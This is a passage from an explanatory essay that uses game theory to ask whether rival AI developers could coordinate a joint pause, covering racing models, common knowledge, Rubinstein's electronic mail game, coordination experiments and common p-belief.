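With more than two developers, the least worried one can break a joint stop for the rest. Suppose five companies put the doom probability at 5%, 12%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with |D| = 9W. Four of them would keep to a joint stop, but the company at 5% would build because it expects to gain 0.5W. The other four then face a race that is happening anyway, and in this model each does better by joining it.

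If m companies are racing, including the one deciding whether to join, and every loser gets −W, joining raises that company's payoff by 2(1 − q)W / m. The second company to join gains (1 − q)W, and the fifth gains 40% as much. The gain shrinks as more companies join but never reaches zero.

The remedy may be narrower than in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Four of the five companies need only assurance that the others will stop, so enforcement has to change the choice of just one. A penalty worth more than half of W would be enough to change that company's choice. A law that applied to all five would not take away anything the other four wanted to keep.

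The conclusion that everyone should follow the holdout rests on the assumption that joining doesn't make catastrophe more likely. If a lone builder has doom probability q₁, and a second builder raises it to q₂, staying out is better whenever

(q₂ − q₁)|D| > (1 − q₁)W.

With |D| = 9W and q₁ = 10%, a company should stay out if joining would raise the danger above 20%. Haste could raise it that far, and so could having two systems, since the loser's AI might also escape control. The post's author acknowledges in the comments that stopping alone may be best in this case, which game theorists call *Harmony*. If both systems get built and each fails independently with probability q, stopping is better whatever the other company does once q exceeds W / |D|, about 11% here. The game would then be a stag hunt only when q is between 10% and 11%. This is an extreme case, though, because two systems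 built with similar methods probably wouldn't fail independently.

A company that stays out of the race can also make a rival that keeps racing safer. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one of her examples, an unsafe system has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The opponent puts all its effort into speed, and a player who chooses full safety has no chance of winning. Full safety is still the player's best choice, because it brings the opponent halfway to being safe. Grace considers the model crude, and its result changes with the numbers, but it weakens the common intuition that a company must race if its rival does.

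Grace argued more broadly in 2022 that people had assumed an arms race without checking the payoffs. When she told friends that nobody had a reason to race if winning meant death for everyone, they objected that even a small chance of survival made it worth racing, because the other side had worse values. She answered that anyone with a vast intelligence at their disposal would probably have a similar chance of creating a good future. Her friends thought a foolish winner might lock in its current values before thinking them through, and she conceded that the question was complicated.

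### The case that no agreement can last

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States and China couldn't sustain a treaty on superhuman AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument that being months behind could mean being behind permanently, that "breakout" would be too easy, and that the incentive to race and the fear that others would act on it would be too great.

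Hunter Ash, writing on social media in 2026, also compared AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and the threat of retaliation keeps its enemies from attacking. Ash argued that, on the safety advocates' own view, building a superhuman AI is the same act as "firing" it. A country that stops would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built one and managed to control it. Ash concluded that deterrence would fail unless the probability of doom were well above 50%.

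The post's author replies that 50% is the right threshold only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. For anyone who thinks doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is only 10%. Retaliation isn't necessary either, since above the threshold a developer has reason to fear its own system. Ash describes the payoff to a party that stops while its rival builds, which doesn't affect q*.

This reply addresses the incentive Aschenbrenner describes better than the fear he describes. Two parties who would each keep an agreement can still race because neither trusts the other. The worse it is to lose, the more confident each must be that the other will stop too. Secret development makes that confidence harder to get, so an agreement may well need inspections even if no party would want to break it while trusting the others to keep it. The reply also does not work against the view that the danger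 is 1% and that winning would be a ninth as good as doom would be bad, because the race is a prisoner's dilemma for anyone who holds that view.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier result. It models a race to deploy first in which a catastrophe would harm winner and loser alike. Because the loss is shared, it cancels out when each player compares its options, so the players race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe. Similarly, in the post's model, q|D| appears in both payoffs when the other developer builds, so it drops out and only W matters. But it doesn't drop out when the other developer stops, because a developer can then avoid the catastrophe by stopping too. The gloomy result therefore applies to developers who are sure that somebody will build.

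Other researchers question whether losing would be so terrible. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a frontrunner and a laggard each choose between racing and a moratorium. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and catastrophe is worth 0. Here W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. A winner that raced has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so even certain victory by racing is worth only 0.85. A player would rather lose safely if that is worth more than 0.85. If W is close to 1, losing is almost as bad as catastrophe, and racing becomes much more attractive.

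Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superhuman AI would give a decisive military advantage, but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that states that care most about survival should also fear that a race will bring great-power war or a loss of control. They call the situation a *trust dilemma*, another name for a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that starts early in case its rival is untrustworthy may remove the rival's reason to hold back.

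### When knowing more makes the race worse

In the games above, developers choose only whether to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful they will be if all of them build. Each of n teams has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners on safety does.

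A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is *enmity*. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster in three example races:

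| Race | Nobody's known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but one that knows a rival is close behind chooses less safety. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't adjust to a close race in this way.

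In the last row, where enmity is lower and skill matters little, the race is safer when every team's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

This doesn't show that developers should keep a joint stop secret. No team in the model can stop, and the information is about how capable rivals are, not whether they have stopped. The teams also choose their precautions once and can't respond to what they later learn. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can damage the trust that an agreement needs.

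### A race that lasts for years

A single-round game can be misleading because real companies make many choices and can react to each other. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies in a race choose safe or unsafe development each round. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending each round. Unsafe development has the higher payoff in every round, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But each unsafe choice raises the company's chance of losing everything at the end, so choosing unsafe development every time may be a bad plan for the whole race. Unlike a catastrophe that harms everyone, this risk falls only on the company that makes the unsafe choices.

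*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment and can pause and restart. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. *Pacing* means advancing no faster than safety research.

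In the simplest version, disaster occurs at a constant rate λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety. Profits grow faster when both firms race than when both pace, by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is below this difference, the firms race, and neither would want an agreement to pace. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because it also loses ground. If λ is above (1 − g)α, a firm slows down even if its rival races, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. If λ is between the two thresholds, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

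With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a smaller danger is enough to sustain pacing. Faster safety research therefore helps the firms cooperate and also makes their systems safer.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a future race removes the prisoner's dilemma. Two firms can agree to pace, and to race forever if either breaks the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh show that this agreement can hold without outside enforcement whenever pacing together is worth more to both firms than racing together. The firms in the model care only about profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

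The threat works only if the firm that kept its word can still respond. Aschenbrenner worries that it couldn't, because a lead of a few months would be decisive. In the model, by contrast, a firm that falls behind earns less but can keep competing. Repeated play therefore offers hope for limits on the many models that companies will train before a lead becomes that decisive, but much less for a stop just before that point.

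Hidden work also weakens the threat. If a firm can race unseen for six months while g is 0.5, it gains a lead equal to three months of progress at full speed before its rival notices. In the middle range of danger, pacing lasts only if such delays are short enough. Contrary to the 2013 model, seeing a rival's progress helps here, because a firm can respond to what it sees.

*Racing to Ruin* models stopping as permanent. Rational firms that can see each other clearly stop once the technology is so dangerous that a firm would want to stop even if its rival already had. Fudenberg and Koh extend this reasoning to any number of firms. Each can stop because it knows that the rest will see it and stop in turn. But the argument requires common knowledge that all the firms are rational. If a firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be the kind that never stops, and firms learn of a stop only after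 a delay, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

When trust between two firms is moderate, a modest improvement in monitoring can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once. If firms can detect a stop sooner, each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, so each would prefer to go second. Only a larger improvement in monitoring restores the equilibrium.

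## What does common knowledge add to everyone knowing?

Developers in a stag hunt may all know a fact but be unable to count on the others knowing it. The tenants who got separate emails about their rent had the same problem, and the meeting in the lobby solved it.

To make the difference exact, let F be a fact, and let E(F) mean that everyone in a group knows F. Then E(E(F)) means that everyone knows that everyone knows F. F is *common knowledge* in the group when every statement in this list is true:

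F, E(F), E(E(F)), E(E(E(F))), and so on without end.

The emails made E(F) true but not E(E(F)). The meeting in the lobby made the whole list true.

### How one event can produce the whole list

Nobody can think infinitely many thoughts, so it may seem that nobody ever has common knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis dealt with this problem in his book *Convention* (1969), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls the first full philosophical analysis of the idea. Lewis starts from a public event, such as the meeting in the lobby, that meets three conditions:

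1. Everyone has reason to believe that the event happened.
2. The event gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it happened.
3. The event gives everyone reason to believe F.

The people involved must also reason in the same way and have reason to believe that they do. Each tenant can then conclude from the meeting that the increase was illegal. Each also has reason to believe that the neighbours know about the meeting and can draw the same conclusion, which gives E(E(F)). The neighbours can reason this way too, which gives E(E(E(F))), and so on at every level. Lewis requires only that the tenants have reason to believe each statement, whether or not they ever think about it.

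Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge" because what a group believes in this way may be false. If the lawyer had misread the law, the tenants would all have been wrong. AI developers could similarly share a false belief that none of them will ever stop.

The economist Robert Aumann gave a different definition in 1976, though the sociologist Morris Friedell had worked out the mathematics earlier. Aumann's definition leads to a test for whether F is common knowledge. We start with the actual situation and list every situation that somebody in the group can't rule out. For each situation on the list, we add every situation that somebody couldn't rule out if it were the actual one, and we continue until nothing new appears. F is common knowledge exactly when it is true in every situation on the list, even those that took a hundred steps to reach.

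### An announcement of what everyone knows

Logicians often illustrate what common knowledge adds with a puzzle about muddy children. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version is set at a barbecue. Suppose Cathy, Jennifer and Mark have been eating spare ribs, and Cathy and Mark have sauce on their faces. Each can see the others' faces but not their own, and nobody says anything. The cook then announces that at least one of them has sauce on their face, and that he will keep ringing a bell until every messy face has been wiped clean.

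All three already knew what the cook told them, because Cathy could see Mark's face, Mark could see Cathy's, and Jennifer could see both. But without the announcement, nobody would have had a reason to reach for a napkin, however many times the cook rang the bell.

After the announcement, nobody moves at the first ring. Cathy then reasons that if her own face were clean, Mark would have seen two clean faces, realised that the cook meant him, and wiped his face at the first ring. He didn't, so Cathy's face must be messy. Mark reasons the same way about Cathy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring.

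Before the announcement, Cathy thought that her own face might be clean, in which case Mark would not have known that anyone was messy. So everyone knew that there was sauce on somebody's face, but Cathy didn't know that Mark knew. After the cook's announcement, she knew that he did, and when he didn't move at the first ring, she could infer that her own face was messy.

With ten messy diners, the first nine levels of knowledge hold before the cook speaks, but the tenth and higher levels don't. The announcement still matters, because it leads all ten to wipe their faces at the tenth ring. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* point out that the diners have to trust the cook. If they think he might be joking, they can't conclude anything when nobody moves.

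A public report about a danger that every AI developer has already noticed could matter for the same reason. No developer would learn anything new about its own models, but each would learn that the others must also know about the danger.

### Two laboratories and an unreliable channel

Without a public event, people may try to build common knowledge by sending messages. Suppose laboratories A and B each want to stop a training run at midnight if the other does, but neither wants to stop alone. They can communicate only over a channel that sometimes loses messages. This example adapts the *coordinated attack problem*, in which two army divisions will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone.

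A proposes the stop. It can't be sure the message arrived, so it asks B to confirm. B confirms, but can't be sure its confirmation arrived. If it didn't, A may think B never heard about the plan, and A will keep building. So B asks A to acknowledge the confirmation, but then A can't be sure its acknowledgment arrived.

If messages can get lost, no number of them is enough for two laboratories to stop together when each insists on being certain that the other will stop. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) gives a short proof about two hikers that also applies to laboratories. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough, and let n be the smallest such number. The laboratory that sent message n doesn't know whether it arrived. If it didn't, only n − 1 messages got through, which by assumption isn't enough, so the other laboratory might keep building.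 The sender therefore can't be certain that the other will stop, which contradicts the assumption that n messages were enough.

This problem can also affect players who, like real companies, don't insist on certainty. In Rubinstein (1989), *The Electronic Mail Game*, the players choose whatever gives them the best result on average, and they still fail to coordinate.

Here is a version of Rubinstein's game for two laboratories, A and B, with made-up numbers. There is a 20% chance that the next model is dangerous, and only A can test it. A laboratory that builds always gets 0. If the model is dangerous, each laboratory gets +1 when both stop, and one that stops alone gets −2. If the model is safe, a laboratory that stops gets −2 whatever the other does.

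If A finds danger, its computer automatically sends B a warning, and each computer then confirms every message it receives. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. On average, 99 messages arrive before that happens. Each laboratory sees how many messages its own computer has sent, and then decides whether to stop.

1. **A finds no danger.** A builds, because stopping would cost it 2.
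2. **B hears nothing.** Either the model is safe or A's warning disappeared. There is a 99.75% chance that the model is safe, so B builds.
3. **A sends a warning but gets no confirmation.** Either the warning disappeared or B's confirmation did. The chance that the warning disappeared is slightly higher, at 50.3%, because B could send a confirmation only if the warning arrived. If the warning disappeared, B heard nothing and is building. Stopping would therefore give A −2 with a probability of 50.3% and at best +1 otherwise, an average of about −0.5. A builds.
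4. **B gets the warning and confirms it, but hears nothing more.** There is again a 50.3% chance that B's own last message disappeared. In that case A got no confirmation and is building, so B builds too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. This is a proof by *induction*, in which each step relies on the one before. Whenever the exchange ends, each lab thinks its last message was probably lost. If it was, the other lab has seen one message fewer, and we know from the previous step that it will build. So neither lab ever stops, even after a hundred confirmations.

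Most people find this result odd. After a few confirmations, both laboratories know about the danger, both know that the other knows, and both would be better off stopping. A is sure to build for its own reasons only if it finds no danger, and after a hundred messages both laboratories know that it did find danger. But Aumann's test still includes the no-danger situation, because a chain of situations, each with one fewer message than the last, connects the actual situation to it. Even a 1% failure rate matters this much because, by the time a laboratory decides, it knows that a message has been lost, and the chance that the lost message was its own is close to 50%.

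The proof also requires each laboratory to trust the other to follow the whole chain of reasoning. If B thinks A will stop after receiving three confirmations, B has good reason to stop too, and the reasoning no longer holds.

Sending fewer messages can help. Suppose A's computer sends one warning and B's never replies. If B stops whenever it gets a warning, A does well to stop whenever it finds danger, since it has a 99% chance of getting +1 and a 1% chance of getting −2, an average of 0.97. B also does well to stop when it gets a warning, because it knows that A is stopping. The two laboratories then stop together 99% of the time when the model is dangerous, even though the danger never becomes common knowledge. They need to agree on the plan beforehand, because it is still an equilibrium for both to ignore the danger.

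The single warning works because A accepts a 1% risk of stopping alone. Paternotte argues in *Being realistic about common knowledge* that existing accounts of common knowledge either demand too much of limited human minds or describe people's state of knowledge too weakly. His alternative is equivalent to a form of *common p-belief*, which replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least p".

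A video call would be a more obvious remedy, since A and B could each watch the other agree. With more than two developers, everyone may have to join the same call. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups that hold public meetings but never all meet at once. Five company heads who speak only in pairs could therefore have the same problem as A and B.

### What people do in experiments

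In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from other knowledge. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In one scenario, a baker could make dinner rolls for a small but certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on a butcher making hot dogs. The butcher would make hot dogs only if the price was high enough. The researchers varied what the baker and butcher knew about the price and about each other's knowledge.

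The table combines rates from two accounts. Thomas gave about 15%, 50% and 85% in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, which reports a talk by Pinker, gives about 10%, just under half and about 90%.

| Knowledge | What the baker learned | Share who tried to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The price is high; nothing about what the butcher knows | 10–15% |
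| Shared | The butcher knows the price too, but doesn't know that the baker knows | about half |
| Shared, one level deeper | The butcher also knows that the baker knows, but not that the baker knows this | about half |
| Common | A loudspeaker announced the price to everyone | 85–90% |

Adding a level of shared knowledge seems to have made little difference, but the loudspeaker announcement made a large one. People evidently can recognise that an announcement is public without working through an infinite list of such levels.

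In these experiments, working together was better for both sides and neither could gain by cheating, so the rates may overstate what an announcement would achieve among AI developers. Even a 90% rate may not be enough for a joint stop. If five companies each independently had a 90% chance of stopping, all five would stop only 59% of the time.

Bolander and colleagues later studied what happens when people have to work out whether they have common knowledge. In pairs, their 802 participants played colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each player knows only their own arrival time. The two do best if they both go to the canteen for coffee, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go to the office. If one goes to the canteen and the other to the office, both can lose a lot of money.

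A player who arrives at 8:50 can't rule out that the colleague will arrive at 9:00 and go to the office. A player who arrives at 8:40 can't rule out that the colleague will arrive at 8:50 and have that worry. The same reasoning continues back to the earliest arrival time, much as in the electronic mail game, so it never becomes common knowledge that there is time for coffee. The players can be sure of avoiding a mismatch only if both go to the office every time.

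Hardly anyone played that way. At 8:40, players chose the canteen about 90% of the time, and at 8:50 about half the time. Nearly half of the pairs in which someone arrived at 8:50 ended up in different places. The online participants started with $10 and could have kept $9.80 by always going to the office, but kept $2.36 on average. They played up to ten rounds without settling on the safe strategy.

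Afterwards, fewer than 4% of participants recognised that no arrival time was early enough to make the canteen safe. Asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89% said it was common knowledge that both players had arrived before 9:00. Bolander and colleagues acknowledge that some may have understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense. Choosing the canteen after an early arrival may also have been reasonable, because a player who expects others to do so has a good reason to join them.

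Laboratories run by people like these would probably assume they had an understanding after two or three confirmations and stop, rather than exchange a hundred and keep building. That makes a joint stop easier to reach than Rubinstein's result suggests, but it also raises the risk that one laboratory stops while the other, which has received slightly fewer confirmations, keeps building.

*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) examines how people recognise common knowledge without working through its levels. In one study, 57 participants watched cartoons of two security guards who both see somebody spill coffee in a library. Participants judged whether one guard had reason to believe a statement with 18 layers of "she knows that I know". When the guards had watched the spill in full view of each other, 89.5% said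 yes. When neither had seen the other watching, 17.5% still said yes, although the guard had no reason to believe the statement.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people mostly rely on a sense that a fact is "out there", and that they sometimes have this sense when they shouldn't. The samples were small, and participants judged cartoon characters' beliefs instead of risking money on their own beliefs.

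### Ceremonies and hints

The political scientist Michael Chwe explained public rituals in similar terms in his book *Rational Ritual* (2001). According to the summary in *Beyond unison*, a paper on group music-making, he argues that rituals generate common knowledge, which lets people solve coordination problems that private information can't, however accurate it is. People standing in a circle, for example, can all see one another and can see that everyone else can too. Prominent advertising can work similarly. Someone deciding whether to adopt a new technical standard wants to know that others have heard of it, and a widely seen advertisement can assure them of that.

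This suggests a reason for company heads to agree to a stop at a joint ceremony, even if their staff have already settled every detail by email. If they sign one text in front of each other, none can later claim not to have known what the others agreed to. Five separate announcements would also be public, but each could describe a slightly different stop. A ceremony can't show that the participants are sincere, though.

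People also avoid common knowledge on purpose, often by hinting. Pinker and James Lee gave participants stories about bribes, threats and sexual advances that varied in how directly the characters spoke. When a character spoke plainly, participants were certain at every level of what the characters thought about each other's thoughts, but when a character only hinted, they became less certain with each extra level. A hint lets the speaker deny the meaning later, which is useful for a driver offering a police officer a bribe.

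Company heads may have similar reasons to be vague, since a plain offer to stop could bring legal trouble or alarm investors. When Demis Hassabis was asked about a joint pause and answered "I think so", other company heads could hear him, but they couldn't be sure what he was committing Google DeepMind to or how their rivals understood his answer. A statement that specified the work to be stopped, the date and the companies that had to join would leave less room for doubt.

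### What the developers would all have to know

A joint stop is easiest to reach when four things are common knowledge among the developers:

1. Building at the current speed is dangerous.
2. Each developer prefers stopping to building if all the others stop.
3. They all mean the same thing by stopping, including which work stops, when it stops and when it may restart.
4. Each developer will comply.

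Common knowledge of the danger isn't enough by itself to secure a joint stop. In the two-developer model from the last section, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of doom is below a threshold. Each developer then gains by building after the other has stopped, even if it is common knowledge that the probability is that low.

Above the threshold, each developer prefers to stop if the other does. But even if both the danger and this preference are common knowledge, a developer that expects its rival to build will build too. It can know that its rival shares this preference and still expect the rival to build, because the rival may expect it to build.

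The developers also need to agree on the terms of a stop. If one company stops training new models while another only delays its releases, each may accuse the other of cheating even though both did what they thought they had agreed to. A fixed date helps too. Pinker told Persuasion that Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right at a single, widely announced moment. A driver who switched a day early would have met oncoming traffic, even if everyone agreed that the change was a good idea.

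If it were common knowledge that everyone would comply, any developer that wants to stop with the others would stop. But developers can't observe future compliance, so they have to infer it from what they know now, and a promise may not be good evidence. Even above the threshold, a company that secretly plans to build wants its rival to stop, because it would rather build alone than race. It would therefore make the same promise as an honest company. An honest company has a reason to keep its promise if it thinks its rival believes it, since it would rather stop together than build alone, but the rival can't tell from the promise alone whether the company is honest.

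*Common Knowledge and Interactive Behaviors* (2000), a survey of the theory, finds that common knowledge can also do harm when people's interests conflict, and that in unequal relationships it may suit some people and not others. The philosopher David Hume described such a case in 1740. Two farmers need each other's help with the harvest, but their corn ripens at different times. The farmer whose corn ripens later sees that her neighbour will gain nothing by helping her once his own harvest is in, so she doesn't help him, and both lose part of their crop. If she had mistakenly thought he would return the favour, she might have helped.

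Something similar could happen among AI developers if four companies would stop together but a fifth would build anyway. While the fifth company's plan is secret, the others may hold back for a while in the hope that it will join them. Once the plan is common knowledge, they lose that reason to wait. But publicity could also help, because the four companies and their governments would know whom to persuade or restrain.

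### Red lights and AI

People who hope that common knowledge could prevent an uncontrollable AI sometimes compare it to traffic lights. Drivers stop at a red light partly to avoid a fine, but also because they know that drivers on the other road have a green light and expect them to stop. Most would stop even without fines. Similarly, the argument goes, developers might give up building uncontrollable AI if everyone understood the danger and knew that everyone else did.

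The argument is strongest against the belief that such an AI is inevitable. If every developer in a stag hunt holds that belief, it can be self-fulfilling. Public evidence that others are willing to stop could end the belief without changing anyone's preferences.

A joint stop differs from a traffic light, which helps drivers take turns. Each driver at a light wants to do the opposite of what the cross traffic does, but in a joint stop every developer has to wait at once. A driver who runs a red light into moving traffic also risks an immediate crash, while an AI developer that keeps building after its rivals have stopped may expect to win the race, if it thinks its own system is safe enough.

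A traffic light is also easy to see and has a settled meaning. Drivers can watch the other cars stop, and they know they can go again in a minute or two. AI developers can't see into each other's data centres, and they have no agreed signal for when to stop or restart.

Some other comparisons people make don't involve common knowledge. Hardly anyone eats unknown mushrooms or climbs into a tiger's cage, but people would avoid both even if they thought everyone else was doing so, as with eating sand in Grace's example.

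A single violation could also do far more harm in AI development than in traffic. Drivers run red lights every day, and a city can tolerate the resulting accidents, but one developer that builds an uncontrollable AI could be enough to cause a catastrophe. For this reason, even supporters of the analogy want regulation in addition to common knowledge, which might reduce the number of people who want to build such a system. Limits on who can obtain large amounts of computing power, for example, would reduce the number of people able to build one.

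## How sure must each party be that the others will stop?

A developer in a stag hunt can't be certain that the others will stop, but it needs only enough confidence to make stopping the better choice. How much confidence that takes depends on what it stands to gain or lose.

### The break-even point

In the two-developer model, building gives a developer the same advantage in the race whatever its rival does. It turns a draw into a win if the rival stops, and certain defeat into an even chance if the rival builds. In both cases the gain averages (1 − q)W, where q is the doom probability and W is the value of winning. Stopping avoids the expected loss from catastrophe, q|D|, but only if the rival stops as well.

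Suppose the developer thinks its rival will stop with probability p. Stopping is then the better bet when

p × q|D| > (1 − q)W,

so the confidence it needs is

p* = (1 − q)W / (q|D|).

At the threshold q*, where the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, p* is exactly 100%. Below q*, p* is more than 100%, so assurance can't help. Above q*, p* falls quickly.

The table gives p* when catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The last column is for five companies that must all stop. It assumes that each of the other four stops independently with the same probability, that every loser gets −W, and that an extra racer doesn't make catastrophe more likely. All the figures are calculated from invented payoffs and don't measure anyone's actual confidence.

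| Doom probability q | Confidence needed in a single rival (p*) | Confidence needed in each of four rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 95% |
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 69% |

A company head who puts the danger at 12% and one who puts it at 30% are both in a stag hunt, and both would sincerely say that they would stop if the others did. That statement doesn't show how much assurance either one needs. The first would need to be nearly sure that every rival would stop, while the second could stop despite serious doubts.

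How bad doom would be matters as much as how likely it is. If a developer thinks doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 5% danger is enough to lower p* to 19%. If it thinks doom is only nine times as bad, no amount of confidence that the others will stop would be enough at the same 5% danger.

The harm from losing to the rival doesn't affect q*, but it does affect p*. If losing were ten times worse than in the original model, a developer at q = 20% would need to be 81% confident that the rival will stop, instead of 44%. A government that thinks losing means conquest may therefore be willing to keep a joint stop but still refuse it, simply because it is only 70% sure that the other side will stop.

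### The safer bet

Sometimes a developer has no idea what its rival will do. Game theorists then ask which choice would be better if the rival were equally likely to stop or to build, and they call that choice *risk dominant*. Stopping is risk dominant when p* is below 50%, which means that q is above

2W / (2W + |D|).

With |D| = 9W, that is 2/11, or about 18%. At q = 20%, a developer facing even odds would expect to lose 1.3W by stopping and 1.4W by building. At q = 15%, it would expect to lose 1.1W by stopping and about 0.9W by building.

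Between 10% and 18%, two developers would both prefer a joint stop and would both keep to it. But each does better to build when unsure whether the other will stop, so each needs positive evidence that the other will. Above 18%, stopping is better on average even if the other developer is only 50% likely to stop, though a developer that stops alone still gets the worst result in the game.

### Almost common knowledge

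A developer's confidence that its rival will stop should depend on the rival's confidence in it. Suppose one company puts the danger at 30% and so needs to be 26% sure that its only rival will stop, while the rival puts the danger at 12% and needs to be 81% sure. If the first company learns that the rival is only 70% sure it will stop, it can work out that the rival will build, so its own confidence falls below even 26%. It therefore has to consider what the rival believes, what the rival thinks the first company believes, and so on, as in common knowledge.

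Real companies never quite reach common knowledge, because someone may always have missed or misread an announcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes approximate versions of common knowledge as more plausible models of what people know in such cases. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) develops the best-known version, common p-belief, which replaces "knows" with "is at least p sure" at every level of "everyone knows that everyone knows."

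We can show that a fact is common p-belief with a shortcut similar to Lewis's public events. We look for an event that, whenever it happens, leaves everyone at least p sure that it has happened. If that event also makes everyone at least p sure of the fact, the fact is common p-belief when the event happens.

The single warning between two laboratories in the last section works this way. When A's warning arrives, B is certain that it arrived and A is 99% sure that it did, so the danger is common 99%-belief. Each laboratory in that game needed to be only two-thirds confident before it would stop, so 99% is enough. In the electronic mail game, the endless confirmations left each laboratory only about 50% sure of the other, which was too little for either to stop.

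This makes a joint stop much less demanding, because the parties no longer need certainty. Suppose two companies have agreed to stop once a joint statement appears, and each is 95% sure that the other has read the statement and understood it the same way. If both have a p* below 95%, and each expects a rival who has read the statement to act on it, it is in both companies' interest to stop. They could still both ignore the statement, since building is also an equilibrium.

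The weak assumption is that a rival who has read the statement will act on it. If each company is 95% sure that the other has understood and 80% sure that it is honest, its confidence that the other will stop is only 76%, below the 81% that a company at q = 12% needs. Wider publicity can raise confidence in the other's understanding towards 100%, but it doesn't raise confidence in the other's honesty.

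*Iterated p-belief* is a looser notion that is easy to confuse with common p-belief. It tests each belief about a belief separately. *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* (1996) proves that in some cases a group almost always passes these separate tests at 99% and yet never reaches even common 51%-belief. This happens because doubts add up. Someone who is 90% sure of one thing and 90% sure of another may be only 80% sure of both. Similarly, a company head who has checked with each of four rivals in turn, and come away fairly confident each time, should be less confident about all four together.

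Even common p-belief is unrealistic among thousands of employees, because one person who was on holiday and heard nothing is enough to break it. But a walkout rarely needs everyone, so each employee wants to know only whether enough colleagues will join.

### When everyone's estimate is slightly off

Economists have studied this problem mostly through attacks on currencies. If enough traders sell a currency, the central bank has to devalue it and the sellers profit. If too few sell, they lose their costs and the currency holds. A joint stop by employees has a similar structure. Let it succeed if at least a share k of them join. Let b be what a person gains by having joined a successful stop instead of staying out of it, and c what a person loses by joining one that fails. Joining is worthwhile when the chance of success is above

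c / (b + c).

If everyone knew k exactly, and knew that everyone else did, there would be two equilibria. Either all join because they expect the others to, or nobody does.

In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found that this ambiguity can disappear in *global games*, where each player sees the true situation with a small error that the others can't observe. In games with two players and two choices, only the risk-dominant choice survives when the errors are small, according to a summary of their result in a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024). Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea to currency attacks with many traders, and their survey *Global Games* (2000) describes how such games often have a single equilibrium.

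Here is how it works for the stop. Each employee has an estimate of k that is slightly too high or too low.

1. Some estimates settle the matter. If k looks to be zero or less, the stop will succeed whatever others do, so a person joins. If k looks to be above 100%, even everyone together would fail, so a person stays out.
2. Someone whose estimate is just above zero thinks that many colleagues probably have estimates below zero and will join. That makes joining attractive for this person too.
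3. The same reasoning then applies to slightly higher estimates, and willingness spreads upwards. Reluctance spreads downwards from the top in the same way, until the two meet at a single value of k.

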